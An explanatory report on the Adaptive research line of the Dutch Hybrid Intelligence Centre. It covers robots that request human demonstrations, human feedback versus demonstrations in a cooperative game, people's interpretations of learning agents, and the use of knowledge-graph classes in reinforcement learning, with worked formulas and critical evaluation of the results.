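# Adaptive AI at the Dutch Hybrid Intelligence Centre: learning from people, from change and from structured knowledge

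## What the Adaptive research line set out to study

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch university research programme on artificial intelligence that works with people instead of replacing them. Its founders use the term hybrid intelligence (HI) for people and AI systems working together to reach goals that neither could reach alone. Adaptive HI, one of the centre's four research lines, studies how an AI system can keep learning from the people around it and adjust to new circumstances once it is in use.

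A surgical microscope at Erasmus MC, the university hospital in Rotterdam, illustrates the problem of machines that don't adapt to their users. In 2020 the hospital had just bought the microscope, a Modus V from the company Synaptive and the first digital surgery microscope in the Netherlands. It has a robotic arm, recognises voice commands and tracks surgical instruments. Dalibor Vasilic, a plastic surgeon at the hospital, called the possibilities endless. Two years later he complained, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it," according to the slides *Hybrid Intelligence* by Frank van Harmelen, the computer scientist at Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam who leads the centre. The microscope had no information about the surgeon's plan or next step, so it could not work out what to do next. This is one surgeon's remark in conversation and not a study of the device, but van Harmelen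 made the microscope one of the centre's case studies. According to VU Amsterdam's *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, the microsurgeons now want to control the camera through AI that understands medical language.

### The centre and its four lines

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) chose the project in 2019 for its Gravitation programme, which distributes money from the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science. Utrecht University's *Utrecht represented on all six Gravitation awards for groundbreaking research* puts the grant at €19.0 million and lists van Harmelen as main applicant and VU Amsterdam as the administering institution. Van Harmelen's slides, from about the project's fifth year, round the grant to €20 million. The project runs for ten years, from 2020 to 2029 according to Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre*.

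Descriptions of the centre give different numbers of universities, mostly because they date from different years. The original six were VU Amsterdam, the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*. Van Harmelen therefore gives the number as seven, as does *Time setter story* (2026), an interview from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO.

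The staff has grown beyond the original plans. Amsterdam Data Science's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence* announced more than 50 doctoral students and postdocs over the ten years. Van Harmelen later counted 75: 30 in a first cohort (2020 to 2023), 20 in a second (2023 to 2026) and 25 the centre was about to hire for 2025 to 2028. About 50 faculty members work alongside them.

The four research lines are Collaborative, Adaptive, Responsible and Explainable HI. Collaborative HI covers AI systems that work in synergy with people, and Responsible HI covers how to keep those systems' behaviour ethical and lawful. Explainable HI covers how people and machines can account to each other for their goals and strategies. The lines overlap a good deal. For example, a microscope that learned a surgeon's habits would be adaptive, but it would also have to collaborate with the surgeon, who would want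 it to explain its movements.

### Why learning has to continue after deployment

The case for the Adaptive line comes from the centre's founding paper, *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020) observe that the settings in which people and machines work together seldom stay the same. Team members come and go, tasks change, relations between colleagues develop, preferences shift, and resources or outside conditions vary. They conclude that "competences cannot be fixed before deployment" and that a system has to learn while it operates, from data, its own experience and dialogue with people or other machines. They consider this necessary for an HI system to function at all, not just for it to perform better.

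In one of their scenarios, a robot dog stays with a teenage leukaemia patient through several long periods in hospital. It answers simple questions about diet or the daily schedule, and passes harder ones to a member of the medical team chosen for their discipline, knowledge and rapport with the patient. It also keeps track of which medical terms it has already explained and monitors the patient's mood. Hardly any of the information it needs for this exists on the day it arrives. Early versions of such systems existed in 2020, though Akata and colleagues called the results preliminary.

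The argument applies to some kinds of change more than others. Developers can prepare for some variety in advance, for instance by training an image model on scans from many hospitals, but they cannot train it on a preference that a surgeon has yet to form. Present-day language models offer an option that the 2020 agenda did not consider, because they can follow a preference that a user types in, with no further training. This helps when the user can put the preference into words and the model still has access to those words. It helps less with a skill that people can show more easily than describe, such as holding a camera at the right angle.

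Continued learning also has drawbacks. Akata and colleagues note a tension between adaptivity and safety, and a problem with record-keeping. If data, settings and concepts all change during use, designers have to build in a history of those changes, or nobody can later trace why the system made a given decision at a given moment.

### The five questions

Akata and colleagues set out five research questions for the line. The surgical microscope can illustrate each of them, although these examples are hypothetical.

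1. How can interaction in a mixed group of people and machines improve a learning system, for example through communicating intent and through asking for and handling complex feedback? A microscope that kept losing sight of a small blood vessel could ask the surgeon to show it the right camera movement.
2. How can learning systems respect societal, legal, ethical, safety and resource constraints, which people might express as explicit rules? The hospital could forbid the arm to come within a certain distance of the patient, and the ban would have to hold whatever the system learned later.
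3. How can learning systems cope with changes in preferences, environments, tasks and resources without relearning everything each time? When a second surgeon with other habits joined the team, the microscope should learn the new habits and keep the old ones.
4. How can the learning mechanism itself change, on the basis of experience and human guidance, so that it works better in fast-changing settings? After ten surgeons, the system should need fewer corrections to get used to the eleventh.
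5. How can researchers combine the adaptivity of machine learning with the precision and interpretability of symbolic knowledge, that is, knowledge in the form of explicit statements? Given the stored fact that an unfamiliar tool is a kind of forceps, the microscope could follow it in the way it had learned to follow other forceps.

In an earlier talk that year, also titled *Hybrid Intelligence*, van Harmelen (2020) listed only three headings: constrained machine learning, transfer learning and neurosymbolic machine learning. The slide leaves out the questions about interaction with people and about changing the learning mechanism. The centre still studied interaction with people in several later projects, which are about people as teachers.

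### Basic terms

Much of the work on these questions uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Reward is a number the agent receives after an action, and in the simplest case a designer decides what earns it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each situation.

The usual formal model is a Markov decision process. Höpner, Tiddi and van Hoof (2022), in *Leveraging class abstraction for commonsense reinforcement learning via residual policy gradient methods*, write it as M = (S, A, R, T, γ). S is the set of states the environment can be in and A the set of actions. The function R gives the reward for taking an action in a state, T gives the probability of each possible next state, and γ is a discount factor, normally between 0 and 1. A policy π assigns a probability to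 every action in every state. Learning then means searching for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward:

J(π) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …]

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over everything that might happen under the policy. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at step 3 counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. The formula has no term for human preferences or instructions, so they have to enter through the reward, the examples, the available actions or some addition to the model. The centre's projects differ mainly in which of these they use.

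Learning by trial and error also takes many attempts. Höpner and colleagues named this inefficiency and poor performance in situations unlike those in training as the two main obstacles to using RL with neural networks in the real world. Both obstacles are worse when a person is part of the environment, since a surgeon cannot repeat an operation thousands of times so that a system can learn from it.

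Learning from demonstrations, in which the system learns a task from examples of a person performing it, is one way to shorten the process. Hou (2025) points out in *Active Robot Learning from Demonstrations for Sub-Optimal Human Teaching* that someone can be very good at a task and still choose examples from which a robot learns little. Active learning lets the system choose which examples to ask for.

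Continual learning means learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones. In *Bayesian Continual Learning*, a project description from the European AI research network ELLIS, the system does not keep all the data from earlier tasks. An ordinary neural network can then quickly lose an earlier ability, because training on a new task changes the internal weights that the old task relied on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

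A knowledge graph stores facts as pairs of items linked by a relation, such as "a goat is a mammal". Some graphs cover a single field such as medicine, while others, like ConceptNet, aim to cover common sense in general. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or facts like these. Stored facts are attractive for an adaptive system because a person can read and correct them, whereas what a neural network has learned is spread over a great many numbers.

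### From the gaps of 2020 to the course of 2025

Several methods already dealt with parts of the problem when Akata and colleagues wrote. Multitask learning aims to produce models that serve a range of tasks, and transfer learning adapts a model from one task to another. In metalearning, a system uses tasks it has already solved to work out how to approach a new one. Automated machine learning selects and tunes an algorithm for a given data set. Multi-objective methods deal with changing preferences by keeping a separate reward function for each desirable feature of a solution, so that a user who comes to care more about speed than comfort can change the balance between the two. Roboticists had built controllers, and even robot bodies, that adapt to their surroundings.

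Researchers had already compared ways of asking people about their preferences, adjusted a search system to its users, and built negotiation software that copes with incomplete knowledge of what the parties want. Akata and colleagues found that none of these approaches combined techniques for learning from data streams or from dialogue, and none included explicit reasoning about which learning technique would best suit the task and circumstances. A person training a new colleague routinely does both, mixing instruction with practice and changing method when one does not work.

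That assessment describes the field before ChatGPT. According to the University of Groningen's *Almost halfway the NWO Gravitation programme Hybrid Intelligence* (2023), Bart Verheij, one of the agenda's co-authors, considered large language models a game changer by December 2023, when the first doctoral students had nearly finished. Courses for doctoral students show how the subject changed. Van Hoof's *2-day graduate course on "adaptive hybrid intelligence"* (2023) announced a course on training RL agents to assist or collaborate with people. Acar, Wang and van Hoof organised another, "Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Hybrid Intelligence", at the Dutch research school SIKS for 20 and 21 October 2025.

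Some of its topics continue the 2020 agenda directly. Safe RL deals with safety, ethical and legal constraints, and multi-objective RL deals with goals that may conflict. Learning from feedback is used when the reward is hard to specify by hand, so the agent has to learn the reward function, or the behaviour itself, from data or interaction. Other topics go beyond what Akata and colleagues discussed under adaptivity. Causal RL gives agents knowledge of cause and effect to help them explain their environment and make better decisions. In multi-agent RL, several learning agents share an environment and must coordinate. Another session dealt with the risk that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

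The clearest addition is a session on RL for language models, with a hands-on demonstration. It covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict their choices. Those predictions serve as the reward. The session also covered group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model produces several answers to the same prompt and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

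These methods work at a scale that nobody at the centre had in mind in 2020. They are relevant to the agenda's question about complex feedback but do not settle it. Developers usually apply RLHF before releasing a model and pool the judgements of many people, whereas the surgeon complained about a machine that did not adjust to one particular user during the work. The course announcement lists no separate session on knowledge graphs or continual learning, although both closely fit the agenda's questions.

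### How the projects connect to the centre

Researchers thank the centre in their acknowledgements and sometimes give its grant number, 024.004.022, but they do not name a research line. This report therefore counts the projects in the following sections as adaptive because each relates to at least one of the five questions. Some are more closely tied to the centre than others.

Funding is the strongest link between this research and the centre. Höpner and colleagues, who used knowledge graphs in RL, acknowledge full or partial funding from the centre, and a University of Amsterdam advertisement places a doctoral position on the same topic within the centre. Two papers on people and RL agents also carry the centre's grant number. *SHARPIE* (2025) presents software for running RL experiments with human participants, and *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) studies how people who watch an RL agent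 understand its learning.

Other work is linked to the centre through job descriptions. Floris den Hengst, whose interests include the balance between adaptivity and control, describes their post as a postdoc position in the centre. In 2025 Baraka advertised a doctoral project within the centre, with van Hoof as co-supervisor, in *PhD position in Interactive Robot Learning (VU Amsterdam)*. These descriptions show where researchers work, but not who funded each of their papers.

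*Give Me an Example Like This* (2024), in which Muhan Hou and co-authors let an agent ask people for the demonstrations it needs, has the weakest tie to the centre. It has no funding acknowledgement, and the connection is through one co-author, Koen Hindriks, who helped write the 2020 agenda and appears on van Harmelen's staff list from that year.

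## Robots and game agents that learn from human teachers

Muhan Hou's doctoral research at VU Amsterdam is about people who are skilled at a task but teach it badly. A good driver recording examples for a self-driving car may steer correctly throughout but record mostly empty road. Hou uses driving to illustrate that rare situations, such as an oncoming vehicle, can be much harder to learn than common ones and may need more demonstrations. The teacher also cannot work out the best set of demonstrations beforehand, because the situations a robot gets into depend on its policy, which changes as the robot learns.

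Hou's earliest method, from 2023, followed the usual practice of collecting demonstrations before training. The robot steered people towards a chosen spread of examples, such as an even one, and then handled unfamiliar situations better. But an even spread covers easy and hard situations equally, so Hou turned to methods in which the robot asks for demonstrations while it is learning. The resulting papers are linked to the centre only through their co-authors Koen Hindriks, who heads Hou's group according to VU Amsterdam's *Social AI*, and A.E. Eiben, who also worked on the 2020 agenda.

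### How EARLY decides what to ask for

*Give Me an Example Like This* presents EARLY, a method that requests demonstrations of whole episodes. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a starting position to success, failure or a time limit. Several older methods request help in the middle of an attempt. The program rewinds the task a little to give the person context, hands over control for a few steps and then takes it back. This is slow, and the person has to stay alert throughout. With EARLY, the agent only chooses the starting position, and the person demonstrates the whole task from there.

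That choice depends on the temporal-difference error, which measures how far the agent's prediction at one step disagrees with what it finds at the next. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. After each step it can compare the old estimate with the reward it has just received plus its new estimate:

δₜ = rₜ + Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)

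The textbook formula multiplies the new estimate by the discount factor γ, which this version leaves out. Suppose the agent expects a total of 400, takes a step that costs 1 point, and now expects 450. The error is −1 + 450 − 400 = 49, so the situation is better than the agent predicted. The next step costs another point and the expectation drops to 300, which gives −1 + 300 − 450 = −151. EARLY averages the absolute errors so that good and bad surprises do not cancel out. This two-step episode would score (49 + 151) / 2 = 100. If the estimates had gone from 400 to 401 to 402, both errors and the score would have been 0.

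The agent uses these scores as follows:

1. It attempts the task from a random starting position, learns from the attempt and calculates its score.
2. It adds the starting position and the score to a list of roughly the last 20 attempts.
3. Once the list is full, it checks where the newest score ranks. In the easiest of the navigation tasks, it asks for help if the score is in the top 35%, or about the top seven. This settles when to ask. The threshold moves with the list, so a score that was ordinary early in training can trigger a request later.
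4. It finds the highest score on the list, which need not be the newest, and requests a demonstration from that starting position. This settles what to ask for.
5. It stores the demonstration separately from its own attempts and draws equally on both when it trains.

The cycle continues after the agent has used up its allowance of demonstrations, but without further requests.

The score measures surprise, not failure. An agent that always crashes from a certain position, and has learned to expect the crash, will have small errors there and little reason to ask for help. The paper acknowledges that if the policy gets stuck in a poor solution, its uncertainty estimates can become much less accurate and the agent may waste its requests.

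### Tests on navigation

Hou and colleagues tested EARLY on three simulated navigation tasks in which an agent must cross a flat map without hitting obstacles or the edge. In the easiest task, the goal is fixed and the starting point varies along a horizontal line. In the next, the goal also varies along a line, and in the hardest, both the start and the goal vary over wider areas. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 1,000 for a crash, and gains 1,000 for reaching the goal. The reward therefore gives it almost no useful information until it first reaches the goal.

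The researchers compared EARLY with four other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator by learning to predict their actions, and GAIL trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. DDPG-LfD combines RL with demonstrations provided before training. I-ARLD requests demonstrations of individual steps during an attempt. Each method had 100,000 practice steps and 60 demonstrations or, for I-ARLD, the same number of demonstrated steps.

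At first, a path-planning program took the place of the human teacher. On the easiest task, EARLY matched the expert after about 40,000 steps, compared with 80,000 for I-ARLD and 97,000 for DDPG-LfD. Only EARLY matched the expert on the two harder tasks. Behavioural cloning and GAIL solved none of the three tasks.

Eighteen people then taught the easiest task with a joystick, using EARLY, I-ARLD and DDPG-LfD in varying order. The agents needed on average about 54,000 steps with EARLY, 69,000 with I-ARLD and 93,000 with DDPG-LfD. Teaching with EARLY took less than half as long as with DDPG-LfD and just over a quarter as long as with I-ARLD. On the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the mental demand of EARLY at 4.56, compared with 8.33 for I-ARLD and 9.06 for DDPG-LfD. The questionnaire's other scales showed no significant differences.

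When participants chose the starting positions for DDPG-LfD themselves, they did not agree on which ones would help. Nine tried to spread the positions evenly, two picked at random, and three began evenly and then switched to random choices. The other four looked for critical positions from which several routes were equally good. All 18 had at least some experience with machine learning.

This supports Hou's premise, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the faster learning came from better examples. EARLY and DDPG-LfD use different RL algorithms, which may account for part of the gap. I-ARLD is a closer comparison, but it requests fragments instead of whole episodes. The baselines don't include a version of EARLY that requests whole demonstrations from random starting positions, which would have isolated the value of choosing those positions.

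### Starting near the goal

The most uncertain starting positions can lie anywhere, so EARLY's requests to its teacher may jump back and forth across the task. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, Hou, Eiben and colleagues (2025) instead ordered the requests from easy to hard. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which a system masters simple versions of a task before moving on to difficult ones.

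The person gives one complete demonstration, for example of a robot arm pushing a cube around an obstacle. The robot starts practising from just before the end, with the cube almost at the goal, where even a clumsy push may succeed and earn the reward. It then adds starting positions ten steps further back along the demonstration, and so on until it reaches the original start. Before each round of practice, the robot makes ten attempts from every group of positions it is still working on. It gives priority to a group where it sometimes succeeds, but in less than 70% of attempts, and then to one where it never succeeds. Once it succeeds in 70% of attempts from a group after a round of practice, it drops that group.

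One demonstration covers only one route, so the robot periodically asks for another. The new demonstration starts as far from the goal as some point on the first one, but in a different direction. The robot moves that point further back along the first demonstration with each request. Each new demonstration also gives the robot a new group of starting positions to practise from.

Hou, Eiben and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with a simulated robot arm. In two, the arm reaches for a goal behind a wall, and the harder version adds a column in the way. In the other two, it pushes a cube to a goal past one or two obstacles. Every method received ten demonstrations recorded from a single human expert. Two of the comparison methods, AWAC and DDPGfD-BC, received all their demonstrations before training.

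| Task | Curriculum method | EARLY | AWAC | DDPGfD-BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, wall | 100% | 100% | 40% | fails |
| Reach, wall and column | 100% | fails | fails | fails |
| Push, one obstacle | 100% | about 40% | about 30% | about 5% |
| Push, two obstacles | over 90% | about 40% | about 70% | fails |

*Approximate final success rates over ten training runs.*

On the easiest task, where EARLY also reached 100%, the curriculum method took about 22,000 steps and EARLY about 70,000. EARLY did worse than AWAC on the hardest task, so asking for demonstrations during training is not always better than receiving them all beforehand. The curriculum method also had the advantage of starting the robot's own practice near the goal, and the results do not separate the benefit of this easier practice from the benefit of the human examples.

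### Did people become better teachers?

Hou, Eiben and colleagues also tested whether a robot's requests could teach people how to teach. They divided 26 participants into two groups of 13, one guided by the curriculum method and one by EARLY. Each participant first gave ten demonstrations of the task with one obstacle, from starting positions they chose. They then gave ten that the robot requested, ten more of their own choice, and finally ten for the task with two obstacles, which they had not taught before.

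The curriculum group's median time for the guided part was about 40% of the EARLY group's, partly because demonstrations that begin near the goal are short. The curriculum group also had a median of five failed attempts while completing ten successful ones, compared with 11 for the EARLY group. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. Many participants complained about the joystick, and the researchers suspect that it hid any difference between the methods.

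Afterwards the curriculum group taught somewhat better. Robots that learned from the participants' later choices succeeded more often than robots that learned from their first choices, by a median of 15 percentage points. For the EARLY group the median improvement was zero. The final success rates differed far more, with medians of 90% for the curriculum group and 0% for the EARLY group, and of 45% and 0% on the new task. But each group's demonstrations went to the algorithm that had guided that group, so these figures also reflect the difference between the algorithms. The change within each group is better evidence about teaching, though if a robot hardly ever succeeds, its success rate may not show that its teacher has improved. The study also had no group that practised without guidance.

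The participants' descriptions make it more plausible that they learned something. Eight of the 13 people in the curriculum group noticed that the robot was learning step by step or working outwards from the goal, and seven said they had adopted a similar order. Only one person in the EARLY group recognised that the robot was asking about situations it lacked confidence in. Five people in that group changed their approach, often without understanding why the robot had needed help in those situations.

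### New tasks and remaining limits

*Robot Policy Transfer with Online Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) used EARLY's way of choosing requests to adapt a trained robot policy to eight new situations, including a different object, an added obstacle and another robot arm. In simulation, its method reached around 100% success in six situations and roughly 70 to 80% in the other two, while the comparison methods mostly stayed at or below 20%. On a real arm, it succeeded in 100%, 80% and 50% of ten attempts in three of the situations, though the software took the object's position from a synchronised simulation. AWAC, one of the comparison methods, also succeeded in 50% of attempts in the last situation.

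One of the two assumptions Hou names behind this work is that the teachers are experts at the task, even if they are poor at choosing examples. The joystick study casts doubt on this assumption, since participants failed so often before they had ten usable demonstrations. Hou plans to take into account whether a person can provide the demonstration that would be most useful to the robot.

The other assumption is that the robot or its operators can reset the environment to any state. A simulator can do this instantly, but in a real workshop someone has to put the cube back. A surgical robot could return a camera to its earlier position, but nobody can undo an incision. Hou wants future robots to learn how to reset a task as well as perform it, and to weigh the value of a demonstration against the difficulty of reaching its starting position.

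### Reward or demonstration?

A person can also teach an agent by judging what it does, which takes less skill than demonstrating the task. Verma and Acar compared the two kinds of teaching in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations* (2022), using Space Cannons, a game they designed for the purpose. The paper has no funding acknowledgement, but van Harmelen presents it in the centre's slides with the ranking "instruction > imitation > baseline", where "instruction" means a human reward for cooperation.

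Two agents each control a cannon and shoot at descending spaceships. It takes 160 hits to destroy a ship, so one cannon can hardly manage it alone. If c₁ and c₂ are the two agents' shares of the hits, agent i receives

rewardᵢ = (1 − |c₁ − c₂|) × cᵢ × 20

With 80 hits each, both agents get 10 points. With 120 and 40 hits, the cooperation factor falls to 0.5 and they get 7.5 and 2.5 points, so even the agent with more hits scores lower than it would have if they had shared the work equally.

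The baseline agents played 150 games with only this reward. For the human reward, a volunteer watched the first games and pressed a key when the agents cooperated. Each press added 1 point. People react late and get tired, so Verma and Acar slowed the game down, paused it for 1.5 seconds after each destroyed ship and let the volunteer take breaks. Feedback during the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. With 30 or more games of feedback, the agents did better than the baseline, and with 60 they earned almost twice its average reward.

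Two volunteers recorded the demonstrations, up to 200,000 moves, by playing together without talking. Agents that learned half from these recordings and half from their own play did modestly better than the baseline. Agents that learned from the recordings alone failed to cooperate, possibly because the recordings did not cover the situations that beginners get into. EARLY also uses an equal mixture of demonstrations and the agent's own experience.

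The order in the slides is therefore correct for the best version of each method. It does not hold for 10 or 20 games of feedback, which were no better than the baseline, or for demonstrations alone, which were worse. Verma and Acar suggest that their training method may not have protected enough against overfitting to the recordings. One person gave rewards and two gave demonstrations, and the study did not statistically test the difference between the methods, so it is weak evidence that rewards generally teach better than demonstrations. The volunteers also did not choose their demonstrations to fill gaps in the agents' knowledge, which is the problem Hou's methods address.

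### What people see when an agent learns

People have to interpret an agent's behaviour before they can reward it. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Bernhard Hilpert, Hou and two colleagues studied these interpretations separately from teaching, by showing people videos of agents without letting them influence the agents. They first interviewed nine people, who thought aloud while watching an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers found four recurring themes in the 264 resulting statements, which were the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

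A larger online study followed, with 34 participants and two simulated robots. One robot cleaned a room without breaking the furniture, and the other pushed a box of medication across a table towards a patient. Participants watched videos of an early, a middle and a late stage of each robot's training, and answered one question on each theme after every video. The researchers divided the 816 responses into 1,105 statements and grouped these into 16 subthemes, four for each theme.

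People could broadly follow how learning progressed. They noticed that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and that the other robot later overtook it, which matched the reward curves. Remarks about missing knowledge had almost disappeared by the last videos. People's explanations were less reliable. In the interviews, one person thought the agent was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. A teacher with that belief might praise a cautious detour and be puzzled when the agent later took a shorter route.

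The researchers in the larger study asked directly about the four themes, so their results cannot show that people would have raised all of them unprompted. The interviewers had also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which invites people to describe it as a thinking being. The sample was 76% male, and the researchers did not measure how much independent coders would agree on the categories. Still, the misunderstandings suggest that a robot that asks for help should also show why it needs it, especially since so few people in the curriculum study understood EARLY's requests.

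Experiments of this kind need a lot of software. *SHARPIE* describes a shared platform that connects existing RL environments and algorithms to a web page for participants, records the data and links to recruitment services. Its planned uses include rewarding an agent in a maze, demonstrating a task to several agents at once, handing over control, and helping villagers and a dam operator agree on how much water to release. *PhD position on Interactive Robot Learning*, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's 2025 vacancy on flexible human input, is for research on robots that learn from demonstrations, corrections and evaluations of whole tasks or single movements. The research is in collaboration with the surgical robotics team that includes Erasmus MC.

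## Adding knowledge graphs to reinforcement learning

Human teachers can give an agent only a limited number of examples, and it may later encounter an object that appeared in none of them. Niklas Höpner, a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, tried to fill such gaps with knowledge graphs. Suppose an agent has learned where to put shirts and dresses and then finds a kimono. If a graph lists all three as clothing, the agent has reason to treat the kimono like the others. This is one answer to the 2020 agenda's question about combining machine learning with symbolic knowledge.

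Höpner received a doctorate in March 2026 for the thesis *Algorithms for knowledge-guided sequential decision-making*, but its work on graphs goes back to the centre-funded 2022 paper. Other researchers had already given game-playing agents extracts from ConceptNet, but these improved performance only when people selected the facts to suit the game. Höpner and colleagues therefore used only facts about which things are kinds of other things, because those facts hold in any game.

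### From goat to animal

In their example, the agent's situation, or state, contains a goat, a sheep, a barn and a spider. A program rewrites this state step by step, replacing things with the classes they belong to:

| Step | Thing 1 | Thing 2 | Thing 3 | Thing 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | goat | sheep | barn | spider |
| 1 | ungulate | ungulate | barn | spider |
| 2 | mammal | mammal | barn | arthropod |
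| 3 | vertebrate | vertebrate | farm building | invertebrate |
| 4 | animal | animal | building | animal |

The program generalizes the most specific entries in the class tree first, so the barn doesn't change until the animals have reached its level. After one step, the agent can no longer tell the goat from the sheep. Treating them alike is useful if the task is to get the animals into the barn, but not if the agent needs wool. The agent therefore keeps every version of the state, with a separate neural network for each.

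Let s₁ be the original state and sₙ the most general version. The network NNᵢ takes version sᵢ and gives every possible action a score. In the simpler of the two methods, the sum method, the agent adds up the scores from all levels:

π(a | s) = softmax(NN₁(s₁) + NN₂(s₂) + … + NNₙ(sₙ))

The softmax function turns total scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Training adjusts all the networks together to increase the reward. However, NN₁ can memorise the right action for each training object. The agent then earns just as much reward in training but learns nothing about classes that it could apply to a new object.

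The residual method changes the training to prevent this. It defines a policy for each level, which uses the scores from that level and all the more general ones:

πᵢ(a | sᵢ, …, sₙ) = softmax(NNᵢ(sᵢ) + … + NNₙ(sₙ))

A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a network's weights to increase the expected reward. The residual policy gradient is:

∇J_res = Σᵢ E[Σₜ ∇θᵢ log πᵢ(aₜ | sᵢ,ₜ, …, sₙ,ₜ) · G]

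G is the total discounted reward for the episode, so actions from successful episodes become more likely. The gradient ∇θᵢ changes each network's weights θᵢ only according to their effect on πᵢ, ignoring the scores from more detailed levels. The most general network therefore learns as if it had to choose the actions alone, so it cannot rely on NN₁. The next network learns to correct the most general network's mistakes, and so on down to the original objects. If an object's class is enough to determine the right action, the detailed networks have little left to correct. The training episodes still come from the full policy, π₁, so the update is only an approximation for the other levels.

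An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for a new object. An agent has to put clothes in either the wardrobe or the fridge. It has one network for classes and one for objects. It has practised with shirts but has never seen a kimono. In each pair of scores below, the wardrobe's score comes first.

| | Sum method | Residual method |
|---|---|---|
| Class network: clothing | 1, 0 | 3, 0 |
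| Object network: shirt | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **Probability of wardrobe for shirt** | **98%** | **98%** |
| Object network: kimono | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Probability of wardrobe for kimono** | **27%** | **73%** |

For the shirt, both methods give totals of 4 for the wardrobe and 0 for the fridge, so the probability of choosing the wardrobe is e⁴ / (e⁴ + e⁰), or about 0.98. The object network never learned about kimonos, so its scores for the kimono are meaningless, and here they happen to be higher for the fridge. The residual method gives totals of 2 and 1, so the wardrobe still has the higher total, but the sum method gives 0 and 1, which puts the fridge ahead. The agents' performance on shirts would not have shown this difference.

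### The household game

Höpner and colleagues first tried both methods on an artificial class tree, where they could control how far the classes determined the right action. When the classes determined it completely, both methods handled new objects as well as an agent that received the ideal classes directly. When the researchers chose the right action at random for half of the objects, both methods did worse on new objects, and the sum method's performance fell more.

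They then used a version of TextWorld Commonsense, a text game in which the agent has to put household objects where people normally keep them. Each game had two rooms, two misplaced objects and three objects already in the right place. The agent earned a point for each object it put away correctly and had at most 50 steps. The table gives the average share of available points and the average number of steps in games with objects that had not appeared in training. Each figure comes from ten training runs with different random seeds.

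| Method | Reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| No abstraction | 0.85 | 29.36 |
| Location facts from ConceptNet | 0.86 | 28.71 |
| WordNet classes, sum method | 0.87 | 26.21 |
| WordNet classes, residual method | 0.94 | 24.04 |
| Hand-made classes, residual method | 0.96 | 20.00 |

When the agent used the residual method with classes from WordNet, a hand-built database of English words, it did about as well with new objects (0.94) as with familiar ones (0.93). Without abstraction, its reward fell from 0.91 with familiar objects to 0.85 with new ones. The sum method's average was low partly because performance collapsed late in training in some runs, but with the hand-made classes it also reached 0.96. So the residual method was useful mainly because the WordNet classes were imperfect. Höpner and colleagues made the other classes by hand, grouping objects according to how the game treated them,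 so 0.96 is closer to an upper limit than to what a ready-made graph can be expected to achieve.

The agents with WordNet classes also needed fewer episodes to learn, and were at most about 20 episodes ahead in a training run of 100. But each episode took more computation, and after the same computing time the reward was about the same with and without the classes. Needing fewer episodes matters more when each one is hard to run, for instance because a person has to take part.

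### Where the classes did not help

Classes from two other graphs made learning worse, especially with the residual method. One was DBpedia, which researchers extracted from Wikipedia. The program had matched many of the game's objects to the wrong DBpedia entries, so the agent was relying on classes that grouped unrelated objects. Poor coverage was not the reason, since DBpedia lacked only two of the 148 objects, the same number as WordNet.

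The problem with ConceptNet was different. It often lists several classes for the same object. An airplane, for example, is an "aircraft", a "heavier-than-air craft" and a "fixed-wing aircraft". Höpner and colleagues represented each class by a list of numbers and averaged these lists for each object. They suspect that similar objects ended up with quite different averages because they shared only some of their classes.

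In a second game, Wordcraft, the agent combines ingredients to make a given target. Classes helped when the agent started with random numbers for each word. GloVe embeddings, which are lists of numbers that reflect how words occur together in large amounts of text, helped more. Adding classes to GloVe sped up learning but did not improve results on new targets. The recipes mostly follow similarity of meaning and seldom follow class rules. One exception is the airplane, which a player can make by combining a bird with something like a machine. One trained agent had learned this as a combination of a vertebrate and a machine.

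The ranking reversed when Höpner and colleagues used only 10% of the possible targets for training instead of 80%. All the methods performed worse, but the agent with GloVe and no classes now came last. The researchers attribute this to the many fine distinctions in embeddings, some of which happen to fit a small training set but are useless elsewhere. Classes are coarser, so fewer of their distinctions fit by chance. This result comes from five runs per method.

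### Are the graphs still useful?

These experiments predate ChatGPT. Höpner's thesis places them in a newer context, where developers first train a model on a large amount of data and then fine-tune it with rewards. The knowledge used in fine-tuning usually comes from the weights learned in the first stage. Höpner proposes building a knowledge graph into the RL algorithm instead.

That makes a language model the obvious alternative, but the 2022 paper compared graphs only with much simpler word embeddings. Even these embeddings did better than classes in Wordcraft with the full training set. A present-day language model also has more of the relevant knowledge than WordNet. The agent learns from WordNet only that a kimono is clothing, and still has to find out by trial and error where clothes go. A language model can usually supply that as well, so the case for adding a graph is now weak for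 everyday objects.

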